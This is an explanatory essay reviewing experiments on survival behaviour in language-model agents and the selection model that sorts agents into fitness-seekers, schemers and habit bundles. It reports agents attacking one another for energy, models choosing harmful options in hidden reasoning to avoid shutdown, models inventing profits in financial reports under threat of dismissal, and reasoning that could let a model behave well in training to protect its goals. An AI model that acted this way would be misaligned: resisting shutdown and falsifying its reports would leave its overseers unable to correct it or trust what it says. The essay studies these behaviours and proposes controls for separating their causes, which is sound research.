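*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) addresses why an agent behaves as it does, which even a complete record of copying would not show. It treats a model's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", such as motives and habits, that become active in different situations. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it leads to causes the pattern to be selected. In reinforcement learning, for example, a pattern that produces highly rewarded actions becomes stronger. Selection can therefore act within a single agent, without a population of agents to choose from.

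Very different patterns can pass the same selection. "Fitness-seekers" aim for something closely tied to being selected, such as a high reward. "Schemers" want something else in the long run and behave well because being selected will help them get it. A third possibility is a jumble of habits that together happen to score well. If all three score equally well during training, selection won't favour any of them. The result then depends on what the learning process already tends to produce, which Mallen and Shlegeris regard as hard to predict.

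*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post, explains that the difference matters because similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes after deployment. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out an important factor, which is how an AI system might change its motives by reflecting on them. In the discussion of the original post, one reader asked how continual learning would affect the model. If selection continues throughout deployment, a prediction has to specify a time, because later selection can strengthen patterns that earlier selection had weakened.

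The model doesn't require humans to do the selecting. When developers assign the rewards, a pattern has to produce behaviour that they approve of, or at least fail to notice. When an agent writes its own memories or training problems, a pattern may be able to strengthen itself more directly. For example, an agent that invents its own problems might come to favour the kind it already solves well. Its score would rise and the pattern would gain influence, even if the agent got no better at the work people wanted. Shao and colleagues measured safety and did not trace individual patterns, so their results don't show that this happened.

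Suppose a company tells four agents with identical records that it will retire them at the end of the month, however well they work. An agent made up of habits would probably carry on as before, and so would a fitness-seeker that wanted only a high score on its current task. A fitness-seeker that wanted to remain in use would lose its reason to work well. A schemer might try to prevent the retirement if it needed to keep running to get what it wanted.

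## What experiments show about survival behaviour in language-model agents

In simulations where nobody told them to survive, language-model agents have killed one another for energy and refused tasks that would destroy them. Evolved robots can behave in similar ways, but a language model has already learned from human text when the experiment begins. In most of these experiments, a fixed model responds to a prompt, and no behaviour becomes more common by being copied.

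### Energy, reproduction and attacks

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight commercial models in a simulated world of 30 by 30 cells, based on Sugarscape, an older simulation in which simple agents compete for food. Moving used two units of energy and staying put used one. A food source supplied 50 units, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also send messages, give energy away, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt gave the agents these rules but no goal.

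Masumori and Ikegami studied reproduction using only GPT-4o-mini agents, with attacks and sharing switched off. An agent could reproduce if it had 150 units. Where food was abundant, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps, which they interpret as a sign of an intrinsic reproductive drive. But their published example prompt lists reproduction as one of six possible actions, so agents choosing at random would also reproduce often, and with enough food their population would grow exponentially too. The offspring ran on the same model as their parents, and Masumori and Ikegami describe no inherited differences between agents, so selection had no inherited variation to act on.

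To test extreme scarcity, one experiment put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. The reported averages and standard deviations are consistent with six trials per model. GPT-4o attacked in five trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in three. One attacker announced, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in five trials.

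No food ever appeared, so an attack could only postpone the attacker's death. Twenty units of energy last 20 steps for an agent that stays still, and the victim's energy could at most double that. But the agents could not have known that no food would come, so trying to survive longer may have seemed sensible.

### A treasure behind poison

In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In one version the path was safe. In the other, a poison zone lay across it, and the prompt warned that an agent stepping into the zone would "die soon". The table shows these results next to the attack rates:

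| Model | Attacked when starving | Followed the task, safe path | Followed the task, poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 100% | 83% |

Three models followed the task in 100% of safe trials but only 33% of trials with poison. If each model again had six trials per condition, the combined counts are 18 of 18 and 6 of 18, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop for GPT-4o-mini amounts to a single trial.

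It is less clear that the agents put survival before the task. On the safe path, agents that followed the task advanced about 14 cells. With poison, even the models that always complied advanced only 6.7 cells on average, which suggests that the poison killed them about halfway. If so, even an agent that cared only about the treasure would have had no reason to enter the poison zone. Survival and the task would really conflict if the agent could collect the treasure but died afterwards.

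The two tests also gave different results about which models protect themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the starvation trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave its energy away but usually avoided the poison. A survival drive should show up across situations, but only GPT-4o usually put itself first in both tests.

In Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, the agents that attacked had no assigned task. Later work sometimes combines this result with the one from the separate test in which agents did have a task. *OpenLife* (2026), a project that places language-model agents in open-ended environments, cites Masumori and Ikegami for the finding that agents under scarcity can put self-preservation, including attacks, before their assigned tasks.

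### Three explanations and how to separate them

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to imitation. Human writing often describes people who flee danger or fight over food, and a model trained to predict that writing learns to continue such stories. Natural selection may have shaped the humans who wrote the text, but that is not selection among AI agents. A model that had learned through imitation to protect itself in every kind of situation would still have a survival drive.

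Alternatively, an agent may protect itself because it has to keep running to achieve its assigned goal. The remaining possibility is selection for persistence among the agents themselves. Four controls would help to separate these explanations:

| Control | Imitation predicts | Survival as a means to the goal predicts | Selection for persistence predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the same rules in neutral words, without "die" or "kill" | Less survival behaviour | No change, if the agent understands the rules | No change in which variants spread |
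| Remove the assigned goal | Survival behaviour remains | It disappears | It remains |
| Choose at random which agents leave copies | No change | No change | It does not build up over generations |
| Vary how much the task threatens survival, but keep the task the same | Behaviour follows how dangerous the situation sounds | It follows what gets the most work done | It follows what leaves the most copies, and changes over generations |

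More than one of these explanations can be true at once, so an experiment may need several of these controls. For example, a model might first protect itself because it imitates people, and selection could then make that behaviour more common.

### Changing the words

Masumori and Ikegami came close to running the first control when they added one sentence to the starvation prompt, telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attacks fell from five in six trials to one. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from three attacks to none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked three times under both prompts.

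The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's original attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since the model behaved differently when the task was presented as a game. Imitation explains the change equally well, because characters playing games in stories also behave differently from characters who are starving. In preliminary tests, replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate" made little difference. A fuller test would also replace the warning about dying with a plain statement that the program stops at zero units.

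How researchers ask the question matters in newer studies too. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 written scenarios in which an AI system faced a threat such as a better competitor. Each model had to choose between an ethical option that might lead to its shutdown and a harmful one that would preserve it. It also had to write two sets of thoughts, one for users and one that would stay hidden, and make a choice in each.

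GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its hidden ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 1.5% and 2.9%, though it refused to choose in about a third of cases. Lu and colleagues treat the hidden answers as a guide to what a model would really do. But the prompt asked for both kinds of answer, and asking for a secret one may lead the model to write as a character with something to hide.

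Lu and colleagues also looked inside models for a pattern of activity associated with self-preservation. Models in which this pattern was stronger tended to make more harmful choices, and altering it changed their behaviour. These results are better evidence of an internal cause than the hidden thoughts are. However, the pattern might represent self-preserving characters in general rather than a value the model places on its own operation. One could test this by altering the pattern in an agent that has to find energy and checking whether it forages and avoids danger differently.

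### Changing the goal

The starvation trials had no assigned goal, so the attacks can't have been a means to one, unless the models inferred from the rules that they were supposed to last as long as possible. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) instead changed the goal and kept the world the same. Their five agents ran on small models and used energy for every token (piece of text) they generated. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions correctly and shut down when they ran out, but another agent could restart them by donating energy.

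The prompt always gave survival as the agents' primary motivation. One condition added the goal of maximising the agent's own energy, and the other added the goal of maximising the group's total energy. Each condition had five runs of 30 rounds. Agents with the individual goal never donated. With the group goal, 29% of one agent's actions were donations. That agent shut down in two of the five group-goal runs and in none of the individual-goal runs.

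Agents told to survive still gave away energy they needed once their other goal had changed. This is evidence against a fixed tendency to put survival first, at least in these models. Hansen and colleagues also let agents sabotage one another's jobs at little loss to themselves, and only one agent did so, four times.

Most of the donations went to the two largest models. Reviving them reduced the total that the agents were supposed to maximise, because they earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units from jobs for each unit they used. The donors may have calculated badly or imitated people who rescue a colleague. Selection can't explain the donations, because nothing passed from one generation to the next.

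### Adding inheritance

Some simulations do let language-model agents have offspring that differ from them. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents know how much energy and lifespan they have left, and their offspring inherit their personality traits with mutations. One agent said, "I am reproducing to continue my legacy." In one experiment in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), offspring inherit a mixture of both parents' attributes, also with mutations. Selection could change how common these traits are, but the underlying model, which turns them into behaviour, stays the same. The remark about a legacy expresses a familiar human sentiment, and a model could produce it in the first generation, before any selection.

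Inheritance in the model itself is harder to achieve. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that when a model copies its own file, the copy is exact, which leaves no variation for selection to act on. Hintze therefore built tiny language models that reproduce by writing a program that trains a new model to write the same program. An error in writing the program can become a mutation.

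In Hintze's experiment, 43 of 60 offspring over three generations were exact copies, and every mutation in the other 17 was fatal because it broke the program. When Hintze added harmless comments to the text, one model made an error in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring inherited it. In further tests, selection improved such models but also favoured more accurate copying, which could eventually end their evolution by removing all variation. According to Hintze, it is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by training its own offspring.

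Passing on instructions takes far fewer resources than passing on weights. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem. An agent started with a balance of 1,000 and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market it was fined 500 for a wrong answer, and in the other it paid 1 for every token it wrote.

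Bankrupt agents disappeared. To replace each one, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable agents and had Claude reword its prompt. The agents had no memory and never learned the rules, their balance or whether their answers were right. In a neutral version, two agents chosen at random disappeared each round and randomly chosen agents supplied the new prompts, which is the random inheritance that the third control requires. These are the averages over ten runs:

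| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The rise in the neutral version could be chance, or rewording may tend to produce prompts that encourage careful work. If so, some of the improvement under fines may have come from rewording rather than selection. The collapse under the token charge went in the opposite direction, so selection is its only plausible cause.

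Writing shorter answers was survival behaviour because it delayed bankruptcy. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent that wrote 160 tokens lost 60 units per round and lasted until the seventeenth. The prompts that spread contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". No agent could have been trying to survive, since none knew that it could go bankrupt. Imitation and an assigned goal may explain why the model obeyed a prompt to be silent, but not why such prompts took over the population.

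The agents got worse at arithmetic because selection favoured those that wrote less, and these also made more mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between an agent's accuracy and its token use. Accuracy earned nothing in the market that charged for tokens, so the result doesn't show that pressure to persist would outweigh a strong pressure to do the task.

### Varying the threat while the task stays fixed

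A market that both fined errors and charged for tokens would put the two pressures in conflict, much as Haasdijk did with poisonous pucks. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest such a market as a next step. The averages from their experiment allow a rough prediction of the result:

balance gained per round = payment − fine × share of wrong answers − token price × tokens

Suppose the fine stays at 500. A careful prompt with 6% wrong answers and 443 tokens would lose an average of 30 units to fines, plus 443 times the token price. A terse one with 90% wrong answers and 160 tokens would lose an average of 450, plus 160 times the price. The two do equally well at a price of about 1.5 per token, so selection should favour careful prompts below that price and terse ones above it. Either kind would need a payment well above 100 to stay solvent for long, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

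This design would also distinguish selection from a reaction to the prompt. If the agents don't know the price, they should behave the same in the first round at every price, and differences should appear only as prompts are copied. If the experimenters tell the agents the price and their answers immediately get shorter, the agents are reacting to the prompt.

Lu and colleagues had four fixed models write financial reports and warned each that it would be dismissed after consecutive losses. In the two profitable years, all the reports were correct. In the third loss-making year, three models each invented a profit in four of five runs, and the fourth did so in two. The false reports were not simple mistakes, because the models understood the task and sometimes altered the original data.

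But a loss both put the model's job at risk and gave it bad news to report, so comparing good years with bad ones can't separate the two effects. Some models might invent a profit to please the board even if their jobs were safe. Rerunning the loss-making years without the threat of dismissal would show how much of the cheating depends on that threat.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents under pressure, has paired controls of this kind. It contains 477 pressure variants built from 257 ordinary software tasks. A variant adds a pressure that might tempt the agent to give a misleading report, and a matching control removes the pressure but keeps the user's objective. The benchmark covers deception in general, but an experimenter could use the same method to study survival behaviour by changing only the threat to the agent, in several steps from none to certain shutdown.

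Lu and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which some models took harmful actions to avoid being shut down. These tests show how a particular model responds to a threat, but without a history of copying and selection, they can't show that selection for persistence produced the response.

### Models that reason about their own training

A model might try to preserve its values during training, which is different from trying to keep running. Such a model could accept being replaced by a successor with the same values. A model that cared only about staying in use might give up any value that made its replacement more likely.

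In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published at the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe reasoning that could help a model preserve its values. While reading transcripts of standard tests, they noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models, which they call update-aware reasoning. For example, it reasoned that training could reinforce a harmful action and make similar actions more likely later. They had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training.

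Højmark and Newman give examples in which GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. They warn that a model with harmful goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, to keep those goals from being changed, and then pursue them after deployment.

This reasoning is not evidence of environmental selection. GLM-5.3 was predicting how training might change a model, and being able to predict selection doesn't mean that selection produced that ability. The transcripts describe no population of competing variants, and the model reasoned about its future behaviour rather than how long it would run.

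The most likely origin of the reasoning is also closer to what the robot work calls task selection than to environmental selection. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming" during reinforcement learning. Metagaming means reasoning about how a test or training environment works and what it rewards. OpenAI has reported elaborate reasoning of this kind in a model near the end of reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities. If thinking about the reward helped a model score well, training would have strengthened the habit because of the score.

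Update-aware reasoning would be more significant if it became common without improving the score. Researchers could follow a model throughout its training and compare attempts at the same tasks with and without such reasoning. If both kinds earned equal rewards but the reasoning still spread, it might be spreading because it limits how much training changes it, although the learning process could also favour it for unrelated reasons. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could remove the reasoning from some training runs and check whether the model's values changed more in those runs.
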